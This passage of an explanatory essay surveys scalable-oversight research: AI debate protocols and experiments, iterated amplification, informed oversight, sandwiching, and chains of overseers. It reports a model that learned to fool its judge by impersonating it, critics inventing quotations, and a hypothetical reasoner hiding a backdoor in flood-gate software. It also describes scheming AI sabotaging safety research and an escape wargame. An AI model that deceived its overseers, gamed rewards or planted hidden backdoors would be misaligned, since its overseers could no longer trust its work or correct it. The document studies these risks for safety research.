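The 2018 theorem assumes the honest side has unlimited computation. To state the water level halfway through 2^1,000 steps, the honest side would have to run half of them, which no computer could do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols that let the honest side win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

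In the simplest version, the advocate writes out its whole computation, including every judgement it expects the official to make. The critic names one step, and the official checks only that step. In the earlier example, a lone prover that falsified one of 1,000 judgements usually went undetected in 29 random checks. A critic that can predict the official's answers would name the false judgement, so the official would have to answer only one question.

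People do not always agree with each other, so another version treats each judgement as a probability. The advocate might estimate that 75 per cent of people would say the wall spoils the old town. If the critic disputes this, a panel answers the question, and the advocate wins if the share who say so is close enough to 75 per cent. The number of answers needed grows with the square of a number K, not with the length of the computation. K is defined so that shifting every such probability by at most 1 percentage point shifts the chance of the final result by at most K points. With the figures in the published protocol, one dispute takes about 20 million answers even when K is 1, so nobody could run the protocol with a human panel as it stands.

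The advocate must also write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time, and both debaters must predict human judgements accurately. Zhang and colleagues add that such theorems define correctness by people's judgements. If the official is consistently wrong about wet clay, the protocol will reproduce her mistake.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits that a judge has to read. Suppose the computation is a circuit of about a billion (2^30) gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The advocate writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes 30 bits, then the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. That makes 33 bits. In general,

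$$\text{bits read}\ \le\ \log_2(\text{number of gates})+3,$$

so doubling the size of the circuit adds a single bit.

No protocol can let the judge read far fewer bits. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, debate can settle exactly the problems in a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE.

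This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The number of bits is also a poor measure of effort, because checking even one could require new soil borings.

### Wrong arguments that neither side can fault

Writing out a whole engineering argument would take a lot of work, so debaters would prefer to expand only the disputed part, as in the halving example, and a dishonest debater can exploit this.

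Suppose an advocate claims that a certain 270-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. The advocate divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both sides know that at least one of the ten claims is false. Neither knows which, because finding out would mean making progress on factoring the number. The critic has to guess which claim to challenge, and the advocate then divides that range into ten again. By the end, the critic has almost certainly arrived at a true claim.

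Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, meaning a wrong argument in which neither side can identify the faulty step. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen in debate experiments. In the flood case, an advocate could split "the clay will hold" into claims about 100 patches of ground. The critic might know from similar projects that one patch will fail, without knowing which.

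### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The paper calls the two sides the prover and the estimator. The protocol was first published in 2025 and has since been corrected.

1. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator says how likely it considers each of them to be true.
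3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly names the direction of that error, and loses if it names the wrong direction. Similar rewards apply when the estimate for a claim does not fit the estimates for its parts.

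Suppose one of the 100 patches is weak and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each patch a 99 per cent chance of holding and the whole claim a zero chance. Both estimates are consistent with exactly one patch failing. If the prover picks a patch and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.01 when the patch holds and loses 0.99 when it fails. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so obfuscation does not help it.

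A dishonest estimator could use the same numbers against a true claim. Suppose all 100 patches are sound and the prover knows it. The estimate for each patch is wrong by only 1 percentage point, so the prover can gain only 0.01 by exposing one, even though the estimate for the whole claim is completely wrong. The protocol therefore protects an honest prover only if the prover's argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest ρ.

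For the 100 patches, ρ is 100, because a single failure makes the claim false. Arguments from many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that this type of clay stays firm, and the claim is that most of the 90 do. At least 15 of the 60 findings, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4.

An honest prover that knows the answer to every sub-claim and has a stable argument can win whatever the estimator does. If the claim is false, an honest estimator can keep the prover's average reward low, even when the argument is unstable or obfuscated. The protocol therefore errs toward rejecting claims, and a true claim supported only by unstable arguments will lose.

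The theorem concerns averages over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict on any one embankment. The estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover it faces, and no one has shown that ordinary training would find it. In the proof, the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step, so with ten sub-claims the factor is about a billion.

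Nobody knows whether stability is necessary, or how many practical arguments have it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that problems will divide into exact arguments, which debaters could prove in Lean, and arguments from noisy evidence, which tend to be stable. The embankment fits neither group well, because the evidence about the clay is noisy but one weak patch is enough to cause a breach.

### Making the advocate avoid fragile arguments

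*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The advocate splits its claim into sub-claims. The critic can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the advocate loses, or pick a sub-claim to dispute.

If the claim about the 90 studies is false, at least 15 of the 60 favourable findings must be false. Even a critic that picks one of the 60 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. Suppose each finding rests on 90 smaller claims in the same way, and each of those on 90 more. One debate through all three levels then exposes a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. About 190 debates, each ending in one question for the official, would expose it with 95 per cent probability. To check everything, the official would have to judge 90³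 = 729,000 claims.

If only 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, one false study among them overturns it, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under this protocol, the critic can instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. This rule seems reasonable when the evidence consists of imprecise human judgements, although it rejects some true conclusions.

This protocol's guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can find a false sub-claim with many fewer queries if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. A better protocol would have to exploit some pattern in how people judge. All these guarantees concern the verdict, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict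 does not limit what else a debater conveys through its choice of arguments.

### Experiments with a hidden text

Most early experiments made the judge weaker by hiding information from it. In a 2018 test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had nineteen people, including twelve students from New York University's debate team, take turns debating and judging hard questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates.

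The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 74 per cent of consultancies, which were also longer than the debates. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill should reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. However, when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate did no better than consultancy.

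Stronger AI debaters did help in the next study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The study used questions from the same collection and had the debating model write up to 16 versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive.

| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
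| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate. As single advisers became more persuasive, judges became less accurate.

The second result is largely due to how consultancy works. If an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and always convinces the judge, the judge will be right 50 per cent of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this baseline can make judges rely too much on the machine, and reports criticism of its use as a benchmark. Most real advisers would be right more than half the time, so beating consultancy is only weak evidence for debate.

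Hiding the story from the judges may also explain much of the gain over judges working alone, because the debaters supplied some of the evidence that the researchers had withheld. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for one that saw only a debate. An official who has never seen the soil borings could benefit from a debate in the same way, but she could also ask to see them.

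Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two effects more clearly by testing AI debaters with AI judges of equal or lesser ability on nine tasks. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. When the tasks relied on an article hidden from the judge, debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone, though not better than giving the judge the article. On mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks where the judge could see everything, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

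They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges found the adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training it on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted wrong answers much less often but rejected right answers slightly more often.

### When the judge can see everything

Debate can also help when the judge is weaker at reasoning than the debaters, but only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was right. The gap in ability was sometimes large, with one debating model able to solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself and its judge only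 12.5 per cent.

The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and the single adviser in the comparison defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong. With three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. With simpler instructions, one of these gains fell to about 7 points. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. With the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference.

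In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the two were about equally good, and the judge checked less once a critic was present, treating its objections as testimony to summarise. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism brought no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairs, so they present this explanation of why some pairs succeeded as a hypothesis, but the official could apply it with little effort. Before relying on a critic, she could test it on past designs whose faults engineers have since found, and see whether it recognises those faults better than she does.

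### People judging unfamiliar facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on people who might start out with false beliefs. Participants with mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate between AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent after a debate.

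In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). Because the debate group started about 10 points lower, the groups' final scores differ less than their changes in accuracy do, and 57.6 per cent is still not far above guessing.

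Combining group members' independent votes after they had read a debate, with more weight for confident members, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Having the members discuss the debate with each other brought no further gain.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same statements. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not given them any prior beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
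|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate had little room to improve their answers and could still lead them to wrong ones.

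Neither study hid a text, but the participants still mostly lacked facts, such as whether a technology had ever existed. A person can accept a new fact without following difficult reasoning. None of the four human studies described here tested people who had all the facts but could not reason from them, like the official, who can read the borings but cannot tell what they imply.

### Training with a critic

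The experiments so far mostly tested debate between models that had not been trained to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an earlier exception. It found that training debaters to win produced a small but significant gain in accuracy for judges who could not read the stories being debated.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. One copy of the Google model solved the problem, another criticised the solution, and the judge's verdict rewarded one at the other's expense. For comparison, they trained the same model to convince the judge without a critic.

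Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance with comments that impersonated the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training it did this in almost every answer, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The steadiness probably matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

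The result depended on keeping the criticism short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because its long criticisms swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the other side reply then recovered most of the lost accuracy. Replies may therefore be more useful in training, or with weaker judges, than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest.

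In a similar experiment that year, Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy improved, but their critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model at the start of training. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Finally, they trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions accurately learned to do so, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. An official might have the same trouble with a critic that correctly concludes the clay is weak but cannot give her a reason she can check.

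## Building a stronger overseer from weaker parts

An official can't use a correct objection she doesn't understand, but she may be able to understand it with help. She could ask one assistant to explain a soil test and another to search the borings for contrary evidence, then weigh their answers herself. If the assistants are AI systems, she can replace them as better ones appear, so her oversight improves along with the reasoner. Paul Christiano developed this idea in stages, starting with what the reasoner should aim for.

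### Acting as the overseer would approve

Many researchers expect capable AI systems to pursue goals. Christiano suggested an alternative, the approval-directed agent. For each action it could take, this agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate the action if she considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to fail more gently than one that pursues a goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the mistake from people who would correct it. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent merely acts carelessly, and the overseer will probably notice.

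The overseer's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and it expects the overseer to know whether it will. If she always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she instead gives −1,000 to crossing a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the agent stops.

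An approval-directed agent takes an action only if both it and its overseer consider the action good, so the less capable of the two limits its decisions. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer considers good, even if it knew better ones. A wide enough search will also find actions that the overseer overrates. A better overseer would reduce both problems. Christiano therefore proposed starting with a human overseer and a weak system and strengthening both together, so that the overseer only has to stay slightly more capable than the system.

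### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this proposal into a training method, iterated amplification. Let H be a human overseer and X the system in training. H working with several copies of X forms a stronger overseer, written Amplify^H(X). Training repeats three steps:

1. H receives a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of X answer these, and H combines their answers.
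2. X learns to give the combined answer directly, without breaking the question up.
3. H works with copies of the improved X and can now answer harder questions.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to answer those, which lets H answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

One test task was to find where an item ends up after a rule for shuffling 64 items is applied up to 64 times. An overseer who can look up the effect of one shuffle can find the effect of two by asking where the item goes first and where it goes from there. Once X has learned to answer for two shuffles, the overseer can use the same two questions to find the answer for four, and six such doublings reach 64.

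If H asks ten subquestions each time, X approximates one copy of H after the first round of training, a team of 11 copies after the second and a team of 11,111 after the fifth. The official could never assemble such a team, but she would only have to divide questions and combine answers. X also learns what she wants from how she combines the answers. If she keeps giving up some of the river view for safety, X will learn to do the same.

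Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five such tasks, with a simple program in place of H. X learned almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to divide questions and combine answers, because a second model learned to imitate those steps.

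Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not show whether people can divide real tasks this way. The shuffling task has an exact rule for dividing it, but nobody has such a rule for the question of whether clay will hold. A person who divides that question badly will get a bad answer even from assistants who answer every part correctly.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a related method called recursive reward modelling. A person trains the first system with her own feedback, that system helps her judge the second, and so on. Her assisted judgements train a reward model, a program that predicts how she would judge, and the new system learns to earn a high reward from it. The method assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for a bare yes-or-no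 answer, but they expect it to hold again if the system also has to explain its answer. In principle, a system trained this way can outperform its assisted overseer, whereas one trained to copy her answers is by design unable to. But the system trained for reward can also learn to exploit her mistakes.

### Knowing what the reasoner knew

Even an overseer more capable than the reasoner can miss something the reasoner knows. Suppose the reasoner writes software that opens the flood gate for anyone who supplies the two prime factors of a certain 270-digit number, and tells the official that nobody knows the factors. If the reasoner made the number by multiplying two primes it had chosen, it knows the factors and can secretly open the gate. A somewhat more capable overseer could read every line of the software and still be unable to factor the number.

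The overseer has to know what the reasoner knew when it produced the answer, a condition researchers call informed oversight. Amplification depends on it because an overseer without that knowledge could reward a harmful answer at any stage and pass the fault on to later stages.

*Informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the reasoner's thought process as well as its answer. In the gate example, the two primes would appear somewhere in that process. But the overseer would have to understand the reasoner's thinking well enough to recognise them, and the page says a more general solution would be better. In the first rounds of training, people might manage with tools for inspecting simple networks. Later they would need help from the systems they had already trained.

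### Judging an argument one step at a time

Amplification also assumes that people can judge small pieces of a problem without seeing the whole. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with factored evaluation, in which different people judge different steps of an argument and a fixed rule combines their verdicts.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The whole claim failed if any step did.

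Ought analysed 49 claims, of which 24 were true, so rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Several judges rated each step and often disagreed widely, so the result depended on how Ought combined their ratings. In the table, the 25th percentile is the rating that a quarter of the ratings fall below.

| A step passes if | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Correct verdicts |
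|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st percentile is above 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| the median is above 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

The best rule Ought reported was right 69 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose it after seeing the ratings, whereas an official would have to choose her rule before seeing any.

Some mistakes arose because no single step contained the fault. For example, a quotation calling a film's activists "rich kids angry at their parents" seemed to support the false claim that they were in high school. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread across the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. In eight cases, judges accepted a false claim partly because they did not notice that evidence was missing. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations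 as rebuttals.

Similarly, three officials might each approve a sound report on one part of the embankment without noticing that nobody had tested the clay at the eastern end. Ought expected that larger arguments and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help. The experiment was small and its judges had little practice, so it is weak evidence against factored evaluation in general. But it shows that dividing an argument into short steps does not by itself make each step easy to judge.

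### Testing non-experts against experts

To test whether an overseer can direct a stronger reasoner, researchers need to know the right answers that the overseer does not. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to arrange this. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the results at the end.

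In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with an AI assistant that made frequent mistakes. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The study used published answers in place of the experts.

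| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined votes of people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone. They learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation so that they could spot contradictions.

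Access to the assistant also made people more confident, sometimes without good reason. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent. When their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

The sample had only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded the best participant from each group because those two did better alone than the assistant did. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which of their methods worked. An overseer of a stronger reasoner would not have this feedback.

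Later debate experiments had a similar design. Debate often helped judges who could not see the story being debated, but in the 2024 comparison it did little for AI judges who could already see everything relevant. The 2022 result may therefore be better evidence that assistance can supply missing facts than that it can make up for missing skill. Sandwiching also requires tasks on which experts are better than the model. Such tasks become rarer as models improve, and there are none for a reasoner that exceeds every expert.

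### One leap or several steps

If a weak overseer can direct a slightly stronger system, that system might direct a stronger one in turn. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed. They treated overseer and reasoner as opponents in a game and gave them Elo ratings, the system chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the reasoner's is E_R, the overseer wins with probability

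$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}.$$

An overseer has a 50 per cent chance of beating an equal opponent, 24 per cent against one rated 200 points higher and 9 per cent against one rated 400 points higher.

Each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn.

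Researchers tested up to 14 models in four games and used the results to estimate the chance that oversight would succeed when the reasoner's general score is 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
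| Debate | Pick the right side | Helps mainly the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Helps both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Helps mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

The debate rate is the highest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from single contests, assuming the best number of steps, and did not test a real chain. The models' general scores spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so a gap of 400 is wider than any in the study.

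More steps mean a smaller gap at each one, but also more chances to fail. Suppose a reasoner's general score is 500 points above the overseer's. Suppose also that every extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that the overseer would have a 200-point advantage against an equally able opponent. With n equal steps, each overseer faces a general gap of 500/n points, and every step has to succeed, so the chance of success is

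$$P(n)=\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(500/n-200)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

| Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |

Two steps are best here, but they gain only 3 percentage points. A chain helps much more when the game strongly favours the overseer. With a general gap of 1,000 points and a 600-point advantage for the overseer between equals, taking six steps instead of one leap raises the success rate from 9 to 62 per cent. If the reasoner has the advantage between equals, a chain only adds chances to fail. With a general gap of 300 points and a 100-point advantage for the reasoner, taking two steps instead of one leap lowers the success rate from 9 to 4 per cent.

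Even a good chain becomes risky if developers have to repeat it for each new generation of systems. If each generation brings a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls below one half after seven generations.

The calculation also leaves out the step of making the stronger system trustworthy. It assumes that when an overseer wins, the stronger system becomes the next trusted overseer, but an overseer who finds a planted fault has learned that the system is not trustworthy.

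### The first link

A chain of overseers also needs a trustworthy first member. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which AI systems do safety research on their successors. Each generation provides evidence that the next is not scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of its own). If the first generation is scheming, it can sabotage the research and approve a successor that shares its aim.

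Supporters of amplification can reply that their chain starts with a person. The earliest systems would be too weak to mislead anyone, and people could inspect them without AI help. This is a good answer for a chain built from the beginning, but it is less convincing for a developer who starts with a present-day model, which already exceeds its overseers at many tasks. That developer would have to solve the problem of overseeing a more capable model before the chain could begin.

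An honest first overseer can pass on mistakes too. If the official always underestimates the danger of wet clay, a system that learns from her combined answers will probably underestimate it as well. Later overseers will then judge new systems by the same faulty standard.

### When many checks share a mistake

Adding overseers helps less when they make the same errors. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the embankment is unsafe, and ten AI reviewers approve it. Each reviewer always approves a safe design and approves an unsafe one half the time.

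- If the reviewers err independently, all ten would approve an unsafe design only once in 1,024 times. After ten approvals, the chance that the design is unsafe is about one in 9,200.
- If they all rely on the same assumption about the clay and so always agree, ten approvals count as one. The chance that the design is unsafe is still about 5 per cent.
- If there is a one-in-five chance that they all share such an assumption, and otherwise they err independently, the figure is about 1.1 per cent. That is about a hundred times as high as when they are certainly independent.

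For numerical estimates, statisticians have a simple formula. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred estimates are worth about two.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that safety research by AI systems is especially prone to this problem. The systems may share training data and even a network, and the people who review their work share biases. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining errors may be unlike any that people make. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.

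The errors can occur without sabotage, even when each study is sound. A developer can become overconfident by treating ten studies as independent when they all depend on one untested theory of how models behave. According to the paper, debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling do not yet have a good way to combine such evidence.

One reply is to make the checks less alike, for instance by using models from different companies, or physical tests alongside simulations. Reviewers can also map which findings depend on which assumptions. Both measures help with known connections, but reviewers may still miss others. The paper also suggests replacing a large body of research with a few new experiments that capture its findings. People could examine those experiments more closely, but someone would have to judge whether they captured the right findings.

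Another reply is that science has always made mistakes and usually corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The paper accepts that repeated testing works in many fields. But nobody can safely release a dangerous system to test whether it is trustworthy, just as the official cannot arrange a record flood to test her embankment.

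AI systems can do useful safety research when the results are easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studied ten known failures, using public benchmarks and automated auditing tools to measure progress. It warns that these measurements only approximate behaviour in real use, and that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The objection about correlated errors applies mainly to such research.

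### Auditing what people understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented production use of scalable oversight protocols at leading AI companies. It argues that the volume of AI-written work may overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for them. It also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he and his colleagues depend more and more on the models: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

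Existing measures of human involvement do not show whether anyone understands the work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026. By the company's definition, a person still supervises that work and approves the results, but does not have to understand them.

The paper proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible would have to explain the work without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis. Together, they would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the software behaves, and know the main findings well. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its permission to release anything.

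This rule would give people a reason to keep up with the systems they direct, and auditors could find widespread ignorance by examining only a sample. For the gate, the city could require its engineers to explain the control software to an outside expert before anyone installs it. But people can understand a design and still be wrong about it. The audits also do not require anyone to explain more of a model's internal workings than the industry generally understands, and a hidden aim would most likely be in the workings that the industry does not understand.
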